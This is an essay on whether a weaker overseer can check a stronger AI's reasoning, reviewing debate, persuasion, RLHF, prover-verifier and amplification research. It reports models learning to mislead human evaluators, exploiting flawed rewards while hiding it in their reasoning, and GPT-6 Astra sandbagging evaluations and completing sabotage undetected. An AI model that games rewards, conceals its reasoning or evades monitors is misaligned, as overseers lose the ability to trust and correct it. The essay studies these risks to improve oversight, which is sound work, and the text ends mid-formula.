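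Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob says that each has a 90% chance of being true and that they can't all be true. Alice has to choose one, and it will probably be true, in which case Bob's 90% is only 10 percentage points too low. If she obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. She earns almost nothing because she can't find a serious mistake in Bob's estimates, just as he can't find the false subclaim.

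They prove a general version of this result. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that needs only moderately more computation and limits her average reward to an amount proportional to how often her original answers are right, plus a small error. But an honest Alice can earn a guaranteed minimum reward against any Bob. Training that maximises Alice's reward should therefore favour right answers.

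The guarantee for an honest Alice requires that she can answer every subclaim correctly and that her argument is stable, which means that small errors about the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε.

For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion follows the majority. To reverse the conclusion, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong, so the argument is stable with ρ = 4. If a conclusion depends on all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10. Bob can then respond to a correct argument as he did to the obfuscated one, by giving each subclaim a 90% probability and all ten together a probability of zero. He would then reject a true conclusion even though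 his estimate for each subclaim is only slightly wrong.

An honest Alice is guaranteed to earn only 1/ρ^(d+1) after d rounds of division. For three rounds, this is 1/256 if ρ is 4, but 1/10,000 if ρ is 10. When ρ is 10, the debate takes no less work than checking all 1,000 final steps. Bob's computation also grows with the number q of subclaims in each round, in proportion to q × 2^(3q), which is 128 for two subclaims and over 10 billion for ten.

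Lack of stability makes the method less useful but not less safe, since Bob can beat a wrong argument whether or not it is stable. However, the guarantee covers average reward over many questions, so individual answers can still be wrong. It also relies on the human's judgment in the last round. An early version of the published proof defined stability incorrectly, and three other researchers found the error and helped correct it in a revision dated July 2026.

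Those three also helped design a newer protocol, which Li and colleagues published later that year. Alice again divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can object that the conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them, and if he is right, she loses. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate moves on to it.

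Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 studies support a drug. If she says that 66 do but the majority is really against it, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a mistake by checking one of them at random. If she says that only 50 studies support the drug, a single mistake would reverse the conclusion, and he would have to check all 50. The protocol doesn't let her rely on such a narrow majority.

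With three levels of claims like the one about 66 studies, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a wrong conclusion. About 200 debates would catch it 96% of the time, whereas checking everything would take 99³, or about 970,000, judgments. The guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on such arguments if its only information about human judgment comes from asking for it.

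Debate is therefore better suited to conclusions that rest on many independent pieces of evidence than to proofs that a single bad line can ruin. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might have debaters prove the mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and debate the rest. This seems sensible, though someone would still have to decide whether each mathematical statement correctly describes the real situation.

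### Deferring to a later self

If the doctor is confident that her later self reasons well, she might accept its conclusions without checking each argument. In 1984, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle for this, called Reflection. Let P₀ be her probabilities today and P₁ her probabilities at some later time. Then

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r.

In other words, on the assumption that she will later consider A 80% likely, she should consider it 80% likely now.

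The main argument for the principle is that anyone who violates it can be led to accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss, which philosophers call a Dutch book. Suppose the doctor thinks there is an even chance that tomorrow she will be 80% sure a drug works, but thinks that even if this happens, the drug has only a 50% chance of working. Today she sells a bookmaker a bet for 50 cents that pays $1 if the drug works, and they agree to cancel it if she isn't 80% sure tomorrow. If she is, she will be willing to buy the bet back for 80 cents, losing 30 cents whether or not the drug works. The bookmaker can add a side bet on what she will believe tomorrow, so that she loses 15 cents in every case.

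Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, discusses several cases in which following the principle would be absurd. Someone about to take a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly should not conclude that she can fly. Someone eating spaghetti may know that she will later forget tonight's dinner and remember only that she has spaghetti 10% of the time. She should not now become 90% sure that she is eating something else. An agnostic may expect to become a believer at a university that teaches different standards of evidence. Whether that is a reason to believe now depends on whether the new standards are better.

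Briggs therefore restricts the principle to people who are certain that they will learn only truths and will respond to them correctly. Responding correctly here means conditionalizing, so after learning E, a person should give A the probability she previously gave it on the assumption that E was true. With that restriction, Reflection follows from the laws of probability and a few idealised assumptions.

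Hardly anyone can be certain of this, so Briggs also offers a version for people who expect some mistakes:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − D,

where D is how much too high the doctor expects the later probability r to be. Suppose her later self is 99% sure that a new drug is safe. The doctor thinks there is an 80% chance that this confidence comes from good evidence and a 20% chance that it comes from the manufacturer's marketing, in which case she would stay at 50%. She should then be 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 89%, sure that the drug is safe, so D is about 10 percentage points.

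A bookmaker can still take money from someone who expects her future self to be wrong. Briggs argues that this doesn't show her present beliefs are inconsistent. She loses because she rightly expects to make a mistake tomorrow, and the bookmaker exploits that mistake when she makes it. Changing her beliefs today to match the mistake would make them worse.

The principle still applies when the doctor expects to learn something real. In another of Briggs's cases, a scientist has strong evidence for a discovery but knows that scientists in her position usually come to doubt their discoveries within three months, for good reasons. Briggs argues that she should already be less confident, even before she knows those reasons. Similarly, if the doctor were sure that her later self had rejected one of her beliefs because of better evidence, she should doubt that belief before hearing the argument.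 But it is hard for her to be sure, because D depends on how reliable her later self is, and she has to estimate that herself.

### Why a proof system can't vouch for itself

A reasoner that works only with proofs might try to replace such estimates with certainty. Suppose the original accepts only statements it can prove in a formal system T, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic. It wants to build a successor that uses the same system but finds proofs much faster. To trust the successor without reading its proofs, the original has to prove that everything T proves is true, which means proving "if T proves P, then P" for every statement P.

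A 1955 theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that this is impossible. If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T already proves P. So the original can get the assurance it wants only for statements it could prove anyway. If it had the assurance for every P, including "0 = 1", T would prove that 0 = 1 and be worthless.

The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P". Arithmetic allows such self-reference.

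1. Suppose T proves L. Then T can also verify that it proves L, and by the meaning of L it can go on to prove P. So if T proves L, it proves P.
2. This reasoning is simple enough for T to carry out itself. Together with the assumption that T proves "if T proves P, then P", it gives a proof in T of "if T proves L, then P".
3. But that is equivalent to L, so T proves L. By the first step, T proves P.

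The original can still check the successor's proofs one at a time, which may be quick even if finding them was slow. Löb's theorem only prevents it from approving all of them in advance. The original could also use a stronger system, made by adding to T the axiom that whatever T proves is true, and then approve a successor that uses T, but not one that uses the stronger system. Each generation would have to reason in a weaker system than the one before, which is the opposite of what we want from an enhanced version. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

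People trust arithmetic without a proof that it is sound, and a reasoner that can act on strong evidence could do the same. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes longer. It treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market and sets them so that no efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

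Garrabrant and colleagues proved that this method has a form of self-trust similar to Reflection. Assuming that it will give a statement a probability above p on some later day, it gives the statement a probability of at least about p today. The bound is approximate because an exact version would fail for statements such as "tomorrow this statement will have a probability below 50%", which is false if tomorrow's probability is above 50%. The theorem avoids this problem by replacing the sharp cutoff at p with a gradual one.

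Logical induction thus allows some of the trust that Löb's theorem rules out for proofs, but with probabilities instead of certainty. The result holds only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use. The result also covers only the same method with more time to compute. If the enhanced version was trained differently, or has something to gain from what the original believes, the original again has to estimate how often such a version is confidently wrong.

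## Does convincing the original show that the reasoning is right?

Researchers have some measurements of how often a strong reasoner talks a weaker judge into a mistake, with both people and AI systems as judges.

The doctor's check can be unsound, if persuasive arguments convince her of false conclusions, or incomplete, if she isn't convinced of true ones. The argument may also be correct but have little to do with how the enhanced version reached its conclusion. Checking it then won't reveal what the enhanced version left out.

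Convincing the original is evidence that a recommendation is right only if right recommendations convince her more often than wrong ones. Suppose half of the enhanced version's recommendations are right, and it convinces her of 60% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Then 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%, of the recommendations she accepts are right. Suppose a more eloquent successor is also right half the time, but convinces her of 90% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. She now accepts 85% of the recommendations instead of 40%, but only 53% of those she accepts are right, which is barely better than the 50% she would get by accepting all of them.

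### AI systems against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI system or a human. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

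| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have said at each point in their old conversations. This improved their results by only one point, which could be chance.

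The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Normally it replied almost instantly with 294 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. It made around 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without the restrictions and 12 with them. Across all the groups, the number of claims correlated closely with persuasiveness.

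The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. On average, those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. Most of the effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

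These experiments did not measure how often a careful judge accepts a false conclusion. Most policy questions have no known correct answer, and the participants were there to chat, not to check an argument, and heard only one side. A doctor who looks up each claim before changing a prescription should be harder to mislead.

Hackenburg and colleagues used an automatic system to check the persuaders' facts. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. The researchers did not vary accuracy at random, so this doesn't prove that false claims persuade as well as true ones, but it looks like the case of the eloquent successor who convinces the doctor almost equally well whether right or wrong. Making the enhanced version argue slowly and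 briefly would help somewhat, although the AI restricted in this way was still as persuasive as the coached debaters.

### Training on approval

Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their AI systems to persuade. A system may also learn to persuade without instructions if its training rewards approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, a reward model learns to predict which answers people will approve, and the language model then trains to get high scores from it.

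One task was to answer questions about long stories, and evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer with the story in front of them. The other was to write programs, which evaluators had ten minutes to test. Training the model raised the share of answers that evaluators approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed the share that were correct. In one version of the reading task, evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. Their judgments were then wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than chance. Acceptance of wrong programs rose from 30% to 48%.

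The trained models' wrong answers had become more convincing. Their answers to reading questions included more believable fabricated evidence and fewer contradictions. Their faulty programs were harder to read, so the evaluators relied on a few simple tests, which the programs passed.

The result is less general than it first appeared. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* points out that the training setup had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model had not seen the stories. In those examples, the model couldn't find the answer and the reward model couldn't check it, so there was little to learn except how to sound right. The critics reran one of the three setups with the full stories, a newer model and written reasoning, and accuracy rose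 from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the tests with people, and they accept that training on human approval creates some incentive to mislead.

Given this criticism, the study is a poor guide to ordinary training, but it shows fairly well what happens when a judge rewards arguments she cannot check. The doctor may be in that position with a much more capable successor.

Later work found the same pattern with a judge that could see the whole problem. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, with a smaller and weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge never saw the correct answers. As training went on, the rewards kept rising while accuracy rose and then fell, and the judge became steadily worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. As an AI system, the judge may have had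 weaknesses that people don't share.

Showing people more of a model's reasoning may not protect them. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged whether eight AI answers were correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Those who saw the model's reasoning, or an explanation it wrote afterwards, accepted more of its answers as correct.

### Does an opponent help?

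Many experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer. Researchers usually assign the expert the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy resembles an enhanced version reporting to the doctor alone.

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had judges answer questions about a story that only the AI debaters could read and quote. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% for judges who had neither the story nor a debate. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges who heard from a single consultant instead agreed more often with more skilled consultants and were less accurate as a result.

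Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, such as mathematics and programming. Debate still beat consultancy, but it didn't consistently beat the judge answering alone. Some of debate's early success probably came from debaters finding the right quotation for a judge who couldn't look for it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites related evidence from human consultancies, where many of the judge's errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant passage.

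Two newer studies tested human judges who already had opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used claims about ten unfamiliar technologies, such as mirror life, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. Each judge in the 2026 study read one short exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5.

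| Questions | Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Unfamiliar technologies | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Unfamiliar technologies | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both studies, but consultancy did not. The judges in Carro and colleagues' study had only two answers to choose from, so 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy on a related claim that the debate hadn't covered rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The researchers count this as evidence that the correction carried over, but a change of that size could easily be due to chance in their sample.

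Consultancy reduced accuracy most among people who were right to begin with. Among judges with mainstream views about COVID-19, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after they heard a single consultant. So a check can also fail by leading the original to give up a true belief.

For AI judges, the effect of debate varies by model. In Carro and colleagues' tests without an assigned prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop may be due to chance. They also had panels of AI judges discuss a debate. In panels where every member ran the same model, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it, even when the members who were right had been more confident. The reverse happened in panels that mixed different models.

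*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. In its experiments, one model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged the solution. The critic helped in three of the five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. The share of bad solutions these judges accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than under consultancy, and they did not reject many more good ones.

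In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors. The judge also checked less when it had a critic, and treated the critic's disagreement as one more opinion to summarise. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible. If a second specialist tells the doctor only that the first is wrong, she has two experts who disagree, but she can look at the evidence herself if the specialist points her to a blood test that the first one misread.

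In these tests, a single independent critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. The doctor might therefore not need a long debate, at least when one checkable counterexample is enough to expose an error.

### Using debate in training

A system in training can search for a judge's weaknesses over thousands of attempts. The mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic would slow this down. One model wrote a solution as Alice and a critique as Bob. A weaker judge then voted eight times on whether Alice was right. For example, if six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

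With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. The gain of two points is small, but Alice also stayed close to her peak as training continued. This stability is useful because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall, and so doesn't know when to stop training.

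The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs, Bob's critiques grew longer until he won on almost every problem. The judge found long objections convincing and rejected Alice's solutions even when they were right. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to at most 150 words, much as a length limit had removed the AI's lead over human debaters. But a critique that short may not be able to explain a subtle error, and the researchers regard the limit as a stopgap.

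This shows that an opponent can protect a weak judge during training, but only on mathematics problems whose answers the researchers knew. Without those answers, they might not have noticed that Bob was winning for the wrong reason. The obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano found would also be harder to rebut in 150 words.

### Solutions written to be checked

A developer can also train the system to make its arguments easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, began by observing that rewarding a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems made its solutions harder for people to evaluate. Such training doesn't reward the model for explaining a step that it doesn't need to write down.

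Their method trains a large model, the prover, against a small one, the verifier, in repeated rounds:

1. The verifier learns to predict which solutions are correct, using examples from all the earlier rounds.
2. The prover receives an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. In the helpful role, it earns reward for solutions that are correct and that the verifier finds convincing. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for solutions that are wrong but convincing.
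3. The new solutions, both honest and deceptive, become training examples for the next verifier.

The verifiers became harder to fool over the rounds, and the helpful solutions became easier for people to judge correctly, even though no people took part in the training. This transfer surprised the researchers, and it suggests that some of the same things make solutions hard to follow for both a small model and a hurried person.

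The checkable prover solved more problems than the model it started from but fewer than a model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. It shrank in later rounds but didn't disappear. For the doctor, accepting the tax means turning down some correct advice because the enhanced version can't yet explain it to her, which is often reasonable when a wrong dose could kill someone.

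The sneaky prover is more worrying, because people became worse at spotting errors in its solutions as training went on. The same method that makes honest arguments clearer also trains a model to hide mistakes well. The training also needs problems with known answers, so a developer who wants clear arguments about drugs or policies has to hope that a model trained on school mathematics will write checkable arguments on those subjects too.

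### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

Kirchner and colleagues distinguish a solution that people can check from an account of how the model found it. A checkable solution is enough if the argument is complete, as it is with the factors of RSA-2048.

Most advice isn't complete in this way. Suppose the enhanced doctor recommends one of two drugs and gives three good reasons for it, all true. But it chose the drug because it had noticed that the original usually approves that brand, and it found the reasons afterwards. The original could check all three and never learn about the equally good reasons for the other drug. If she had known how the enhanced doctor chose, she would have asked for them.

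Reasoning models seem to make this easier to detect, because they write out their thinking before they answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, tested whether that writing is faithful, meaning that it mentions what influenced the answer. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint had influenced it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

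They also trained models on tasks with a flaw that let a wrong answer earn full reward. The models learned to exploit the flaw in over 99% of cases, but in most of these tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. An overseer who read only the written reasoning would have seen a plausible argument for the wrong answer.

These models are now old, and the tests may exaggerate the problem for harder tasks. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, but it has difficulty carrying out a plan with many steps without notes. If the model needs the notes, an overseer who reads them is more likely to find out what it is doing.

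That advantage seems to be shrinking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra that September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitor noticing, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the finding that monitorability was lower "across most output token lengths", so shorter reasoning alone doesn't explain the decline.

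OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, though most of the evidence comes from tests in which people instructed it to evade the monitor. The company reports that in a simulation of over 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is good news if the monitor catches both models equally well, but some of the drop may come from missed cases if the monitor depends on written reasoning and Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's.

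The model's design may also matter. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which can run information through the same layers of the network several times before producing the next token. A model that can work out more inside the network has to write down less. Several experts told Fortune that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until people could no longer read any of the reasoning. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI researchers had helped write a 2025 paper that called the monitoring of written reasoning valuable but "fragile".

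The doctor's safest policy is to treat the enhanced version's reasoning as a source of leads. She may learn from it that a brand name influenced the choice, which is important to know, but even if it contains only good medical reasons, she still has to check whether they are enough.

### What a proof checker settles

Machine-checked proof avoids most of these problems. In Lean, a program tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. The check is as reliable for long proofs as for short ones. Once a proof is complete, its eloquence, its origin and its author's motives don't affect the result. A false statement could pass only if the checking software or the axioms were faulty.

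In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten open problems. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, finding the solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens at Sol's prices. People then worked with the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model wrote a Lean proof of each result. In February, OpenAI had submitted ordinary written proofs to a mathematics challenge, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that their correctness is "hard to establish without expert review".

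Some of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that those without them could contain errors. When a result has a Lean proof, a mathematician can run the checker and concentrate on whether the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. Otherwise she has to follow the whole argument, and she can miss an error that looks like a routine step, just as a judge in a debate could. A manuscript without a Lean proof may be correct, but a reader who can't follow its argument has much less reason to believe it.

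Even with a perfect checker, someone has to compare the formal statement with the original problem. The Lean community's chat archive records a case from an earlier OpenAI project. A line that should have described a function g described f instead, which made the theorem much easier. The model gave a valid proof of the wrong theorem. A reader noticed the typing error, and one of the developers explained that students had written the formal statements and naturally made mistakes. With a research problem, a similar error might be hidden in a definition that only a few specialists understand.

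A checker also doesn't test whether a result is new. Scientific American reports that experts who studied the August results say two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without proper credit. A correct proof can therefore still give a misleading impression of what the model discovered. A proof can also be valid without teaching anyone anything. Lean's leaderboard for AI systems, for example, accepts any correct solution that passes its tests, even if it is unreadable.

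Before a proof checker could help show that a dose is safe for a patient with weak kidneys, someone would have to define "safe" and supply facts about the drug and the patient as assumptions. Lean could then confirm that the conclusion follows from them. If one of those assumptions was the lecturer's false claim that 40 mg is harmless, Lean would still accept a valid proof that 40 mg is safe.

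## Do the gains and the good intentions survive repetition?

A doctor's false belief about kidneys does limited harm if it leads to one wrong dose. It can do far more harm if she trains a fast system on her answers, uses that system to help train a better one, and repeats this for many rounds, because each round builds on the last.

### The full loop

In iterated amplification, a person, H, first trains a fast system, A₁, by answering questions or rating its answers. H then works with many copies of A₁, perhaps spending an hour on one question and consulting A₁ thousands of times. This slow combination, the amplified rule A₁⁺, oversees the training of a new fast system, A₂. H and copies of A₂ then oversee the training of A₃, and so on.

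The overseer takes a lot of compute to run, but training may not require it often. If A₁⁺ uses a thousand times as much compute per decision as A₂ and checks one in 10,000 of A₂'s decisions, it adds only about 10% to the compute used.

ALBA, Christiano's 2016 scheme of this kind, rests on two lemmas:

1. If a fast system is aligned, the amplified system built from it is also aligned, and it is more capable.
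2. If an overseer is aligned and more capable than the system it trains, the trained system is aligned.

If H is a suitable overseer for A₁, the training lemma implies that A₁ is aligned. The amplification lemma then implies that A₁⁺ is aligned and more capable than A₁, so it can oversee A₂, and the argument repeats for every later round. The proof of the policy improvement theorem also adds one step at a time, but each of its steps is proven, while Christiano gave only informal arguments for his lemmas.

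The gains also have to exceed what distillation loses. If each amplification added ten points of ability and each distillation lost four, the system would gain six points a round. If distillation lost ten, the system would never improve, however many rounds it ran. More rounds also won't help if there is an obstruction that amplification can't overcome.

In practice, developers might train one system continuously and use its latest version to help the overseer. This avoids training many separate systems, but a system that has learned to manipulate H could then influence the ratings used to train it. Those ratings might reward manipulation and so perpetuate it. Christiano suggests that H should sometimes judge without the system's help, or use an older version of it.

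### The action the overseer misjudges

The argument for the training lemma is that a more capable overseer should detect any harmful behavior the learner could try. Suppose A₂ can tell that a treatment would damage a patient's kidneys. A₁⁺ is more capable, so it should also be able to tell, and it will rate the treatment low. A₂ therefore has nothing to gain by recommending it.

Christiano calls this the weakest step of his argument. An overseer can be more capable overall and still judge some actions worse than the learner does, and the learner may pick an action its overseer misjudges. Suppose there are 1,000 treatments, and the overseer rates 999 of them correctly. The best of these gets the 90 points it deserves, but the remaining treatment gets 95 when it deserves 10. A learner that picks at random will hardly ever choose the bad treatment, but one that picks the highest-rated treatment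 will choose it every time, even though the overseer is right about the other 999.

Yudkowsky gives the example of a program that solves Rubik's Cubes but also uses the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals, which an overseer could easily miss. Testing that the program does nothing else is much harder than testing that it solves cubes, because there is no end to the other things it might do.

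Christiano replied that the overseer should be able to inspect the learner's internal workings as well as its output. For example, the learner could share part of its neural network with a system trained to explain its decisions. Developers would also have to search for situations in which the learner would behave badly. He agreed that both problems are hard, and said that if either proved impossible, he would mostly give up on the approach.

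### Knowing whatever the learner knows

Universality is the requirement that the overseer knows everything the learner knows. Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* attempts a definition. Let E(X) be our own best estimate of some quantity X, E_O(X) the overseer's estimate, and E_L(X) the learner's. The overseer dominates the learner if

E(X | Φ) = E(E_O(X) | Φ)

for every X and every reasonably simple fact Φ about what the two of them believe. In other words, whatever we find out about their beliefs, we still expect the overseer's estimate to be right on average. If the overseer thinks a drug has a 20% chance of being safe and the learner thinks it has a 90% chance, we should say 20%. If learning of the disagreement would make us say 40%, we must suspect that the learner knows something the overseer has missed.

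Most learners don't state their beliefs, so the definition covers any belief we could reasonably infer from what a system does. Suppose a program outputs 1 for 113,327 and would have output 0 if the number had not been prime. It "knows" in this sense that the number is prime, even if it can't answer questions. No single overseer can know more than every possible program, so Christiano asks for a method that produces a suitable overseer for any given program, ideally one only slightly more powerful than the program.

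Universality would repair the argument for the training lemma. If the learner chooses one treatment over another because the overseer rates it higher, and we trust the overseer more than the learner or ourselves, we should expect the chosen treatment to be better. We would then have no reason to expect the learner to fool the overseer, though this wouldn't prove that the treatment is better. Christiano considers that enough, since it would remove the original reason for worry. He also accepts that a search through many learners might find one that does fool the overseer, so the overseer has to know whatever the whole search process knows.

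Trained neural networks make this difficult because they use rules that work for reasons nobody understands. Suppose a network trained on a million eye scans finds a faint pattern that predicts kidney failure. The overseer can't ignore a pattern that works, but if it has the training records, it can check that patients with the pattern usually did develop kidney failure, and then use the pattern itself.

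A harder example is a learner that predicts events in a room by simulating every atom in it. If a person is in the room, the simulation may contain a lot of information about what they are thinking, which the overseer has to extract from the positions of atoms. Christiano lists several practical schemes, including HCH with tools for inspecting neural networks, and thinks none of them is likely to be universal without further ideas.

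### How small failures multiply

Even if both lemmas are nearly true, small failure rates can grow quickly. Suppose a fast system gives a disastrous answer to one input in a million. H calls it 100 times to answer a question, and a single disastrous reply ruins the result. The amplified system then fails on about one question in 10,000. If distillation preserves that failure rate and H again makes 100 calls, the next system fails on about one question in 100. In a third round, the chance that none of the 100 replies is disastrous is about 37%, so the system fails on about 63% of questions.

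Ordinary mistakes usually do less damage than deliberate sabotage. In the review of 40 blood pressure drugs, one mistaken report might not affect the choice. Christiano was more concerned about a copy that occasionally works against its user, because it could write its answer to mislead everyone who relies on it.

He hoped to control this growth with reliability amplification, which combines several copies into a group that fails less often than any of them. In the simplest version, three copies vote. If each is wrong with probability ε, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

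ε³ + 3ε²(1 − ε) = 3ε² − 2ε³,

which is about 3ε² when ε is small. An error rate of 1% falls to about 0.03%.

The component that takes the majority vote can also make mistakes. According to Schulman (2003), the mathematician John von Neumann noted that this method can't make a computation reliable if that component fails at least one time in six. Even if it reports the wrong result only one time in 1,000, the output will still be wrong about that often, however good the three inputs are.

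Combining the two calculations shows when voting can offset the errors added by repeated calls. Making 100 calls raises the failure rate from ε to about 100ε, and a vote among three complete runs then lowers it to about 3 × (100ε)², or 30,000ε². This is less than ε only if ε is below one in 30,000. A system that fails one time in a million therefore becomes more reliable with each round, with about three failures in 100 million after the first. If a system fails one time in 1,000, its failure rate rises to 2.5% after one round with voting and 98% after two.

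Christiano saw several reasons why voting would be harder for a group of advisers than for a computer:

- There may be many good answers. If 99 good treatments and one bad one are equally likely to come up, and the copies can't recognise one another's good ideas, the group can't get the error rate below 1%. He therefore has the three copies discuss their proposals and vote for every one they approve of.
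- A plan may depend on what one copy has in mind. If the group follows that copy's plan and the copy later fails, the others may not know how to continue, so all of them need to understand the plan well enough to take over.
- A bad copy may be much smarter than the good ones. Two honest people are unlikely to outvote a superintelligence that can persuade either of them.

Voting also fails if an input misleads every copy. Christiano used the term "security amplification" for the problem of making such inputs harder to find. One remedy is to let each person in HCH see only short, simple messages, which are less likely to contain something harmful. But *Towards formalizing universality* points out that people have knowledge they can use only when they see a lot of information at once. For example, a doctor allowed to read only ten words at a time might be very hard to manipulate but unable to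 recognise a sick patient.

Training on ratings may be safer than training by imitation. If an overseer rates actions from 0 to 1 and gets a random one in 100 ratings wrong, the errors change an action's average rating by at most 0.01, so a disastrous action will still have a low average. But a system trained to imitate the overseer may learn to behave disastrously one time in 100.

### A million steps without an error

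*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether voting could stop errors from accumulating in a very long task. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading language models of the time usually failed with more than five or six disks.

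Their system gave each move to a separate run of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Each run received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to give the next move and the new position. For each move, the system kept asking for answers until one had k more votes than any other.

If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

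1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

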